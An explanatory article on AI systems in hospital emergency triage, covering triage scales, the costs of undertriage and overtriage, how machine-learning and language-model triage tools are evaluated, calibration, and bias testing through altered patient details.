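# AI Triage and Patient Allocation in Hospitals: Calibrated Confidence, Clinician Oversight and Evidence of Safety

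## What hospital allocation decides and what errors cost

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Hospitals do it because patients often arrive faster than doctors and beds become available. Allocation is the wider job of assigning each patient a place in the queue, a specialty or doctor, a ward, or a level of care such as intensive care. Nurses and doctors have long made these decisions using printed triage scales, phone calls and experience. Some hospitals now also use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past patients' records, and large language models (LLMs), which process and generate text.

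An invented patient, a 68-year-old woman who injects insulin for diabetes, walks into an emergency department on a Saturday evening, weak and short of breath. A triage nurse talks to her for a few minutes, measures her pulse and oxygen, and gives her an acuity level, the urgency category that sets her place in the queue. This is the first decision an AI system may take part in, and the one based on the least information. The second comes after a doctor has examined her and the first blood results are back, when someone must decide which specialty will take her. She goes to cardiology if the problem is her heart, or to general medicine if the cause is still unclear. If she stays, the third decision is whether she needs a bed on an ordinary ward or in intensive care. That choice determines how closely staff watch her, and the wrong ward can itself cause harm.

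### How a five-level scale works

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association owns the ESI, and its *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for the nurse to answer in order.

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, she is level 1.
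2. Is this a high-risk situation, or is she newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, she is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the visit probably use? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, two or more give level 3. Several different blood tests count as one resource and a blood test plus a chest X-ray as two, while tablets and crutches count as nothing.
4. Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation under 92% is a reason to reconsider the level.

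The woman with diabetes is awake and making sense. The nurse sees no immediate danger but expects her to need blood tests and an X-ray, which puts her at level 3. Because her pulse is 108, the rule is that the nurse must reassess her, but the nurse decides whether to move her up to level 2.

Other countries use similarly structured scales, including the Manchester Triage System, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale. The main difference is that the ESI sets no waiting times. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the Korean scale, a level 2 patient should get care within 10 minutes and a level 3 patient within 30.

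In practice, an ESI level still strongly affects how long a patient waits. According to ACEP Now, an emergency physicians' magazine, departments see high-acuity patients within minutes and often send low-acuity patients to a separate fast track, while level 3 patients face long waits and an uncertain course. Between 50% and 70% of all patients are at level 3, so the scale is least informative for the largest group. ENA also warns that colleagues press triage nurses to downgrade patients when the department is full. Recorded levels can therefore reflect crowding as well as the patient's condition, which complicates training a model on them.

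### Who pays for each error

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent category than the condition requires. It harms the patient, mostly by delaying care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, measured that delay in 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. Among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, undertriaged patients waited 46.1 minutes for a doctor to order the chest scan, compared with 37.2 minutes for correctly triaged patients. For the order of a drug to slow the heart, the waits were 48.3 and 30.7 minutes. The undertriaged patients also stayed in the department 64 minutes longer. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, the difference was only 2.4 minutes for the scan order but 33.3 minutes for blood-pressure drugs, whose benefit in that condition is uncertain.

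For one common type of heart attack, the differences were less than a minute. The nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram (ECG), and the typical patient had one ordered within five minutes whatever the triage level. A good routine can apparently keep a triage error from delaying care. Triage errors may not explain all of the delay in the other two groups, because patients with unusual symptoms are harder to triage and to diagnose, and statistical adjustment probably doesn't fully account for this. The study didn't follow patients to see whether the delays harmed them.

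Overtriage means giving a patient a more urgent category than the condition requires. The patient is seen sooner and may never know about the error, but may have unnecessary tests. Most of the harm falls on staff and on the people behind that patient in the queue. That harm is harder to measure because crowding has many causes, but crowding is dangerous. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which patients admitted during overcrowded periods had a 34% higher risk of dying within ten days.

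Reducing undertriage usually increases overtriage, and vice versa, so someone has to decide how much of each to accept. For trauma patients, the American College of Surgeons has suggested tolerating 5% undertriage and 25% to 35% overtriage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. No comparable standard exists for emergency patients in general.

### How often people get it wrong

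An AI system should be compared with the nurses it would assist, who often make triage errors themselves. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They found that nurses mistriaged 32.2% of these visits, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%. MDedge reported that nurses in the same hospital system were less accurate with children, triaging only 34.1% of more than a million visits correctly and overtriaging 58.5%.

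Few visitors to an emergency department are critically ill, so undertriage can be common among them even though the rate across all visits is only 3.3%. Of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention, nurses had assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2. They had assigned some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs to level 4. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients. Users of insulin or related diabetes drugs had a 30.3% higher risk than other patients, which is relevant to the woman in the example. These figures are for version 4 of the index; ENA has since published version 5.

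To define correct triage, five emergency physicians and three nurses ranked treatments by how critical they are, and a program then compared each patient's triage level with the care that followed. A level 3 patient who later needed a breathing tube counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. Clinicians who checked 200 records without seeing the program's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time. But because this standard relies on hindsight, a nurse's sensible precaution can count as an error. The standard is also somewhat circular, because Sax and colleagues suspect that a high triage level leads doctors to order more tests, which would then make the high level look right.

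Error rates vary with the standard used to judge triage. In *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* (2019), Moon, Shim and colleagues had three experts decide the true Korean triage level for 1,267 patient records, and the experts disagreed with the nurses on duty on 14.7% of them. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 ESI studies that defined urgent patients as those who died or were admitted to intensive care. The index caught about 82% of these critically ill patients, with single studies ranging from 46% to 100%. The hospitals and patients also differed, so the standard can't explain all of the variation. Still, a vendor's claim that a system "beats nurses" means little unless we know which standard the vendor used.

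Nurses can agree with each other and still be wrong. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 69 Swiss nurses the same 30 written cases. Agreement between the nurses was good (0.78, where 1 is perfect) and 78% of them felt confident in their ratings, but they matched the official answer only 59.6% of the time. They tended to make the same mistakes. For example, only one of the 69 gave the right level to a patient with chronic lung disease, breathlessness and fever.

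Agreement between raters varies more when they triage real patients. Ganjali, Golmakani and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*, found a weighted kappa of 0.701 between nurses and physicians for 400 patients in Iran. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the weighted form gives partial credit for near misses. Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, found a kappa of only 0.20 to 0.30 when three senior Israeli nurses and a physician rated 100 patients from their records. The gap is partly because the second study's kappa gave no credit for near misses, and partly because its raters put most patients at level 3, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa.

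### What kind of system, and who decides

In decision support, the system recommends and a clinician decides. KATE, a machine-learning product that ENA promotes in partnership with its maker, Mednition, alerts triage nurses to cases that merit a second look. The nurse then keeps or changes the triage level.

Automatic allocation means that the system's decision takes effect unless a human intervenes. The same software can work either way. If it placed the breathless woman in the level 3 queue and the nurse could then choose to move her, that would be automatic allocation. Under this arrangement, a wrong level stands if a busy clinician does nothing.

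Rule-based systems apply conditions that people wrote down. In *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2008) studied a computerised version of the Manchester scale that nurses used for 16,735 children in the Netherlands. The nurse chose a flowchart for the complaint and the signs that applied, and the program calculated the urgency. Anyone can trace how the program reached its result, but it can't account for a combination of signs that the rule-writers didn't foresee.

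Risk models learn from past records how patients' findings relate to an outcome, such as intensive care admission. They then estimate a patient's probability of that outcome, called the predicted risk. Other triage models learn to reproduce the urgency levels that staff assigned. Song and colleagues trained one on Korean emergency visits, treating the nurse's or physician's level as the right answer. The model matched that level in 61.0% of cases and chose a less urgent one in 21.7%. Song and colleagues call these less urgent choices undertriage, but they are undertriage relative to the staff's decisions, and staff also make mistakes.

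LLMs can work from the free text of a triage note. In 2023, Ben Haim and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much more cautious than the physician, placing 58 of 100 patients at level 2, compared with the physician's 19. Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) tested the later GPT-5.2 on 1,000 simulated cases in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*. It recognised 94.5% of the high-acuity cases when given a nurse–patient dialogue. That share would probably be lower in real use, because another model wrote the dialogues from prompts that contained the correct triage level, and the text may well have revealed it.

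### Turning a risk into a decision

A predicted risk doesn't affect who gets priority until the hospital picks a threshold. Patients whose risk is at or above that threshold get priority. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom become critically ill.

| Predicted risk at triage | Patients | Became critically ill | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 100 | 30 | 70 |
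| 5% to under 20% | 150 | 13 | 137 |
| Under 5% | 750 | 7 | 743 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

If the hospital sets the threshold at 20%, the model flags 30 of the 50 critically ill patients and leaves the other 20 in the ordinary queue. Its sensitivity, the share of critically ill patients it flags, is 60%. It also leaves 880 of the 950 other patients unflagged, so its specificity, the share of patients who are not critically ill that it leaves unflagged, is 93%.

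With the threshold at 5%, sensitivity rises to 86% (43 of 50) and specificity falls to 78% (743 of 950). The hospital finds 13 more ill patients and gives priority to 137 more people who didn't need it, or between ten and eleven for each additional ill patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm waiting does and on the department's capacity. The lower threshold flags 250 patients, so if a department can see only 120 quickly, the other 130 will still have to queue.

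The AUC describes the ranking and ignores the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. The ill patient is in a higher band in 36,059 of them, and the two share a band in 9,082, which count half. So:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{36{,}059 + 4{,}541}{47{,}500} \approx 0.85$$

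Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The model's AUC is 0.85 whether the hospital misses 20 ill patients or 7, so a good AUC can't show that a system is safe. Wandl and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.83 for death and 0.88 for intensive care for the ESI.

Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) described the same trade-off in their review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. They projected that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections depend on assumed thresholds and illness rates, and nobody has yet measured the changes in a working department.

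### Predicted risk is not confidence

Suppose a model gives the breathless woman a 10% risk of going to intensive care. That estimate can be very certain even though the risk is low. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies, about 100 of every 1,000 patients like her will go to intensive care.

Confidence is the model's probability that its own recommendation is correct. Suppose it recommends level 2 for her, and "correct" means the level a panel of experts would choose. Nearly any panel would want a patient with a one-in-ten chance of intensive care seen quickly, so the model might be 95% confident in level 2 while predicting a 10% risk. For a young man with a twisted ankle, the risk of intensive care is close to zero, but the model might be only 55% confident because the choice between levels 4 and 5 depends on whether he needs an X-ray.

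Clinicians will therefore see the woman if the hospital sends them high-risk patients, and the man, whose case matters much less, if it sends them low-confidence cases. The worrying case is a third patient, whose risk the model put at 1% without a blood pressure reading because nobody had taken one. Sorting by risk alone would leave that patient at the back of the queue.

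## Testing a model on past patients

A hospital can cheaply test whether a model would leave sick patients at the back of the queue by running it on the records of the department's past patients. These records contain the nurse's decision and what happened afterwards, and the model's mistakes harm no one. Most published evidence on AI triage comes from tests like this.

A model's score depends heavily on four choices: what counts as the right answer, what information the model gets, what it is compared with, and which hospital the patients come from. Favourable choices can make a mediocre model look excellent.

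### What counts as the right answer

The nurse's own category is the most convenient answer to check a model against, because every record has one. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, describes an early test of this kind at the University of California, San Francisco, which drew on 251,000 adult visits. For each pair of patients, an LLM read the clinical notes and picked the more urgent patient, and the researchers checked its choice against the nurses' ESI levels. Healthcare Dive reported that the model agreed with the nurses on 8,940 of 10,000 pairs without seeing any vital signs.

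That is a good score for predicting what a nurse would do, but it doesn't measure whether the nurse was right. A model trained on nurses' categories also learns some of their errors. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of records, because one nurse overestimates urgency and another underestimates it, but the model learns errors that many nurses share as if they were correct.

In an invented example, 100 patients have records resembling that of the breathless woman with diabetes. Thirty of them need level 2, but the nurses recognise only 10 of these and put the other 90 patients at level 3. A model that can't distinguish between the 100 records recommends level 3 for all of them, because that is where the nurses put 90% of such patients. It agrees with the nurses 90% of the time but undertriages 30 patients, compared with the nurses' 20.

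Shared errors of this kind exist. Sax and colleagues found more undertriage among insulin users and Black patients, and *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a 41% higher chance of undertriage for Black men than for White women. Deleting race from the training data wouldn't necessarily help, since other details in a record can stand in for it. Treating nurses' triage levels as the correct answers in a test also penalizes a model for catching something the nurse missed.

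A panel of experts provides better labels for testing a model. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* tested LLMs against three kinds of label: nurses' initial levels, levels that experts agreed on afterwards, and model cases from the ESI handbook. It treated the nurses' levels as the least reliable. But panels are expensive, so the samples are small, and experts disagree too. In a French study, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026), three senior emergency physicians rated 657 patients from transcripts and vital signs. They disagreed on 155 of them before discussion. The physicians didn't know how the patients had fared. This matters because knowing that a patient died makes almost any symptom look alarming.

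The remaining option is to use what later happened to the patient, such as admission to intensive care or death. This doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the triage, but treatment affects it. Suppose a man with a severe allergic reaction gets adrenaline within minutes and goes home that evening. He did well because he was seen quickly, but a model trained only on outcomes could learn that patients like him can safely wait.

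Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, reduce this problem by counting some treatments as bad outcomes. In their study of a Chinese hospital, a patient had a critical outcome if, within 72 hours, the patient died or staff moved them to intensive care, put in a breathing tube, started a drug to support blood pressure or gave certain other emergency treatments. A doctor's order counted only if staff carried it out. This definition includes more of the patients whom treatment saved, but it also makes the outcome depend partly on doctors' habits, because one doctor starts a drug where another waits.

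Since each answer key has its own fault, it makes sense to use two. A hospital can check outcomes for every past patient, ask a panel to rate a sample, and then look closely at patients whose outcomes don't match the panel's ratings, such as the man with the allergic reaction.

### What the model could have known

A fair test gives the model only the information the nurse had at the time. This is hard to do because a stored record contains everything that happened during the visit. If the data include a blood test that a doctor ordered an hour later because they suspected sepsis, the model can learn from the doctor's suspicion. This problem, which researchers call leakage, raises the model's score in testing, but the score falls in live use because the test hasn't been done yet.

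Wu and colleagues guarded against it by using only data recorded up to the moment when the nurse completed the electronic triage form. They also excluded anyone who had already had a critical event by then. They had set aside 30% of the patients for a final check, but had already looked at those results in an earlier analysis, so they didn't count them as independent validation. Instead they relied on the other 70%, repeatedly tuning the models on some of those patients and scoring them on the rest. The best model had an AUC of 0.833, and logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, had 0.821. Of the five methods they compared, only the support vector machine did clearly worse, at 0.752.

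Even so, the study selected patients using information that nobody has at triage. The hospital triaged 61,384 adults on the electronic system in those years, but the study drew only on the 2,518 who went on to observation or hospital care. Of the patients in the final analysis, 11.6% had a critical outcome, a much higher share than a triage nurse would see among all arrivals. At the chosen threshold, about 29% of the patients the model flagged had a critical outcome. That share would probably be much lower if the model were used on everyone who arrives.

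*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) points out a related problem with existing LLM evaluations, which give the model all the information at once. A nurse hears "I feel weak", then asks about breathing, then sees the pulse. The paper traces the models' errors to relying too much on the patient's opening statement as later evidence comes in. A test on finished triage notes can't detect this, because the nurse has already decided what to write down.

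### What the model has to beat

Accuracy means little unless it is compared with a simple baseline. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy on 50 written cases. Half of the cases were emergencies, so sending everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. In the invented department of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are critically ill, labelling nobody critically ill would be 95% accurate but would miss all 50.

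It is more useful to compare a model with existing triage. A systematic review by Ashour and colleagues, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in October 2026, covered evidence up to the end of 2025. It included 27 studies, but only four, all published between 2018 and 2021, were similar enough to pool. These four tested how well machine-learning models predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, and their pooled AUC was 0.874. In each study, the model's AUC was between 0.065 and 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

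Part of that gap comes from how the measure treats ties. Most patients share the middle level of a triage scale, which produces many tied pairs, and each tie counts as only half a correct ranking. A model that outputs a probability has few ties. The scale therefore scores lower for being coarse, even where its coarseness makes no difference to who gets seen first.

Ashour and colleagues are cautious about the models. They checked 14 prediction-model studies for bias and rated one as low risk, seven as unclear and six as high. The problems were mostly in the analysis. Few studies reported calibration properly or tested the model at another hospital.

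Their projections of missed illnesses and false alarms per 10,000 visits come from scenario modelling, which applies a model's sensitivity and specificity to an assumed rate of critical illness. If 500 of 10,000 patients (5%) are critically ill, a model that raises sensitivity from 80% to 84% misses 20 fewer of them. If its specificity is 89%, compared with 90% for the nurses, it also raises 95 more false alarms among the other 9,500. Halving the assumed illness rate would halve the benefit but barely change the number of false alarms.

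The largest direct comparison between nurses and a model comes from six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai system in New York. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict whether the hospital would admit each adult patient. The comparison was prospective, since the nurses recorded their predictions before anyone knew the outcome. Over two months in 2024, 574 nurses made predictions, and the analysis covered 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%.

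The published figures imply that the hospitals admitted about one patient in five, so predicting "goes home" for everybody would have been right about 80% of the time. Of every 1,000 patients, about 196 needed a bed. The nurses identified 127 of them and wrongly flagged about 115 other patients, while the model identified 139 and wrongly flagged about 90. The model did better on both counts, so its lead wasn't just the effect of a lower threshold for flagging patients.

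Adding the nurse's vote to the model did not improve accuracy. With a stricter threshold, the model alone reached 86.7%, and the two combined reached 86.2%. The model had already used the nurse's judgement, so this result does not show that the judgement is superfluous. The model's inputs included the nurse's written note and the ESI level the nurse had assigned, which was one of the three strongest single predictors. The vote was also only a yes or no, so it did not record how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses who felt certain of an admission beat a scoring tool.

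Admission is also different from urgency. A patient with a broken hip needs a bed but can often wait for a doctor, while the man with the allergic reaction needs a doctor immediately but often won't need a bed. The Mount Sinai model could help to plan beds, which is the use Nover and colleagues propose. They didn't test it on who should be seen first, or run it live.

### Whose patients

The weakest test is to split one hospital's records at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other, because both parts reflect the same nurses, forms and local habits. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones, as Nover and colleagues did, at least shows whether the model still works in later years. External validation, which tests the model at a hospital that contributed no training data, is the only one of these tests that shows whether it works at a new hospital.

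It might not, for many reasons. Another hospital may see older patients, record breathing rates less carefully, or admit people to intensive care at a lower threshold because it has more beds. The review by Ashour and colleagues gives a rough range for this variation. The AUC at a new site would probably fall between 0.803 and 0.922, the 95% prediction interval. A model at the bottom of that range would do about as well as conventional triage did in two of the four pooled studies, with an AUC just under 0.80.

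Written test cases have the same weakness, since someone has to choose them. In the 2024 study *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, LLMs scored 57.8% on traditional cases and 67.6% on cases designed to match what people ask about. For emergencies, they scored lower on the second set (50.0%) than on the traditional one (66.7%), but there were too few emergencies to be sure of that difference.

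A hospital should test the model on its own past patients before relying on anyone's published figure, and it needs more of them than one might expect. Suppose it runs the model on 1,000 visits, 50 of them by critically ill patients, and the model misses five. The measured miss rate is 10%, but with so few critically ill patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 22%. With 10,000 visits and 50 misses among 500 critically ill patients, the range narrows to between about 7% and 13%. The precision depends on the number of critically ill patients, so even a test on many visits can be imprecise if it includes few of them.

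### Tests of large language models

Hospitals and universities have tested many LLMs on triage, and the models undertriaged between about 1% and more than half of emergencies. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

The Lille study shows how a good figure can fall apart. Lansiaux and colleagues built three systems, and the best combined FlauBERT, a small French language model, with a standard classifier. They report that it matched the expert panel in 90.0% of cases and undertriaged 4.6%. They also report that it was right on every patient it had trained on and on only about half of the new ones. There were 526 training patients and 131 new ones, so the two groups together give:

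$$\frac{526 \times 1.0 + 131 \times 0.5}{657} \approx 0.90$$

This matches the headline figure, so the headline almost certainly includes the patients on whom the model trained. The results for high-acuity patients support this, since they cover all 90 such patients in the study, only 19 of whom were in the validation group. On new patients, the system was right about half the time.

The comparison with nurses in Lille is no more reliable. Lansiaux and colleagues report that the nurses came within one level of the panel only half the time, which would put about 330 patients more than one level off, but elsewhere they count only 47 such patients. The sample covered just 0.9% of the department's visits because fewer than ten volunteer nurses made the recordings, probably when the department was calmer. Lansiaux and colleagues warn against clinical use, citing as a main reason severe overfitting,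 meaning that the model memorised its training patients.

A study from Hong Kong is more convincing. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 real triage notes, with senior nurses as the reference. It ran the model once with instructions only and once with retrieval, in which the system first looks up relevant passages of the local triage guideline and similar cases from a database of 3,000 visits. Retrieval raised exact agreement from 54.2% to 80.2% and cut overtriage from 28.8% to 12.7%. Undertriage was low both without retrieval (1.7%) and with it (1.3%).

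Those last two figures differ by one patient, four against three. With three misses in 236, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.7%. Wong and Wong also checked the system against outcomes. It flagged 124 of the 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, compared with 117 for the nurses on duty. We don't know how it would perform at other hospitals. The database came from the same hospital as the test patients, and its cases carried the triage categories already on file, so retrieval can reproduce that hospital's triage habits, good and bad.

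*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses with ChatGPT 4o (May 2024 version) and Grok 3 on 1,505 children in Istanbul, using a paediatrician's rating as the reference. The nurses undertriaged 34.5% of the children, ChatGPT 14.8% and Grok 16.6%. Of the 129 children whom the paediatricians considered critical, the nurses recognised 48, ChatGPT 107 and Grok 126. Grok recognised the most partly because it also rated many other children critical, and nearly two in three of its critical ratings were wrong.

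The nurses recognised 59.5% of the critical children who had a chronic illness, but 28.3% of those who didn't. The study left out ambulance arrivals and injuries, and none of the children was at level 1, so it can't show how well either model works for the sickest children. Aygun and colleagues also didn't check whether two paediatricians would have agreed.

| Test | Model | Patients | Judged against | Undertriage |
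|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lansiaux and colleagues | FlauBERT plus classifier | 657 adults | Three emergency physicians | 4.6%, apparently including training patients |
| Wong and Wong | DeepSeek-V3 | 236, all ages | Senior triage nurses | 1.7%; with retrieval 1.3% |
| Aygun and colleagues | ChatGPT 4o | 1,505 children | A paediatrician | 14.8% |
| Aygun and colleagues | Grok 3 | The same children | A paediatrician | 16.6% |

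The last column isn't a sound basis for ranking the models, because the studies counted errors differently. Wong and Wong merged the five levels into three bands and counted only errors that crossed between bands. Aygun and colleagues counted every one-level error. The same model could score 2% by one rule and 15% by the other. All of these models are also well behind the current ones, and a result for one version doesn't carry over to the next.

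A result from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, reported in April 2026, doesn't belong in the table. It probably comes from Brodeur and colleagues (2026). *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* lists their work among studies of LLM triage, but in their preprint the model read emergency records as they stood at triage and named the likely diagnosis. This didn't test whether it could judge urgency, since a model can name the right disease and still misjudge how long the patient can wait.

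### When the answer format creates the error

ChatGPT Health seems to have made that mistake. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 for the general public, not for hospitals, but the argument over its test also applies to hospital systems. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It undertriaged 52% of the emergencies. According to Medical Economics, in one asthma case it correctly identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

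Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, suspect that the test's format caused part of this. A multiple-choice test makes the model reply with a single letter, for example C for seeing a doctor within 48 hours or D for going to the emergency department. In an earlier replication with the same cases, Fraile Navarro's team gave several models an asthma emergency 25 times as a multiple-choice question and 25 times as a question they could answer in their own words. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models picked the right letter between 0% and 24% of the time, but gave the right advice every time in their own words. Two Claude models did no worse with multiple choice.

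The later study examined the internal activity of three smaller open models to find where the error arises. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect from this activity whether a case was an emergency. While the model was processing the patient's story, the classifier distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.95 in both formats. The signal was weaker just before the model produced its answer letter, when most of the measured activity related to the multiple-choice instructions. The models apparently represented the emergency internally but lost some of that information before producing the letter.

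Free text doesn't always improve accuracy. It raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it by 10 in the larger Gemma 3 12B. It also lets a model give conditional advice, such as going to hospital only if blood pressure is above a certain value, which someone then has to assign to a category. Across all cases, the replication found a much smaller gap than in the asthma case, with 70.1% accuracy in natural conversation and 63.6% in the structured test. The format explains some of the failures that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, but a model that is wrong three times in ten is still not safe to use with patients without supervision.

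Bad advice can also come from the way a model weighs the two kinds of error. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates this from medical judgement by asking a model, in separate queries, for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as sending someone in unnecessarily, the model should send the patient in whenever the probability *p* satisfies

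$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

With *r* at 9, the threshold is 10%. A model that estimates a 30% probability of an emergency and still advises waiting is behaving as if a missed emergency were less than two and a half times as bad as a wasted trip. Adding one sentence to the instructions about how much worse a missed emergency is might correct that, but more medical training wouldn't.

A hospital should therefore test the model in exactly the form staff will use. If the software will prompt the model for a level from 1 to 5, the test should do the same, with the same instructions and model version.

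### Changing one detail

A model can do well on average and still treat some patients worse than others. The usual test is to take a patient's record, change one detail that shouldn't affect urgency, and see whether the priority changes. In 2023, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* did this by adding "Black" or "White" to 45 written cases. Forty-five cases were too few to detect a small difference, since a shift of seven percentage points would be about three cases.

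Jarrett and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger study, published in npj Digital Medicine. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) explains that the researchers took real emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival. They tested three open-source LLMs on identifying which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. With neutral records, all three models' accuracy was well above chance. The researchers then added details, such as a psychiatric history or frequent visits, and repeated the test.

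*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports on 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of patient detail. A switch was harmful if it moved priority away from the patient who later deteriorated. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

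Stigmatising wording caused harmful switches more often than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from content rather than tone. One example from UT Southwestern pairs "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe different medical situations, and a nurse would want to know about the second. A cleaner test would change only the tone.

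The researchers added the details themselves, so the details had no connection to whether the patient deteriorated, which limits what the outcomes can prove. If real frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same symptoms, a model that ranks them lower is following a true pattern. Switching the details therefore can't show, on its own, whether the model is prejudiced or merely following statistics. Following the pattern could still harm a frequent visitor who is having a heart attack, and the old habit of not taking such patients seriously may have helped to create it.

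Other researchers did find effects of social background. Omar and colleagues (2025), in Nature Medicine, gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each rewritten for 32 patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that some triage priorities changed when only the profile changed. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than the cases called for, and recommended scans more readily for high-income patients. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that careful prompting reduced the bias but did not remove it.

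The two results conflict less than they seem to. Omar and colleagues looked at one patient at a time and counted any change in the recommendation, including changes to scans and referrals. Jarrett and colleagues made the model choose between two patients and counted only the switches that hurt the patient who got worse. A slight shift in how urgent a patient seems would show up in the first design, but would show up in the second only if the two patients were almost equally urgent. The studies also used different models and partly different patient traits. And finding "no consistent effect" of race across three models and two hospitals doesn't rule out an effect in one model or hospital.

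Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, found that differences in triage between male and female patients were strongest within certain racial groups. A hospital that tests a model for differences by sex and by race separately could miss this pattern.

A hospital could run this test itself on 1,000 pairs of past patients who had the same triage level, where one patient in each pair later went to intensive care. Suppose the model correctly puts that patient first in 700 pairs. Staff then add "17 visits in the past 12 months" to that patient's record, and the model switches to the other patient in 70 of the 700. Before attributing the switches to the label, staff should run the unchanged records a second time, because an LLM can answer the same question differently on different days. If 20 pairs switch without the label, it accounts for about 50 of the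 70. The hospital could then hide visit counts from the model and repeat the test. Hiding recent heroin use would be riskier, because it may be why the patient is drowsy.

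## Checking whether the model's probabilities are right

A model can rank the sicker patient higher in nearly every pair and still give everyone the wrong risk. This wouldn't matter much if staff used only the ranking, but hospitals usually act when a patient's estimated risk passes a threshold, so the estimate itself has to be right.

A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a probability *p*, a fraction *p* have the outcome. With $\hat p$ for the model's probability and $Y=1$ for a patient who has the outcome:

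$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 5% risk of deteriorating, and the department escalates anyone at 6% or above to a senior doctor. If 80 of the patients deteriorate, the group's true risk was 8%. By the department's standard, a senior doctor should have seen all 1,000 patients, but the department escalated none of them.

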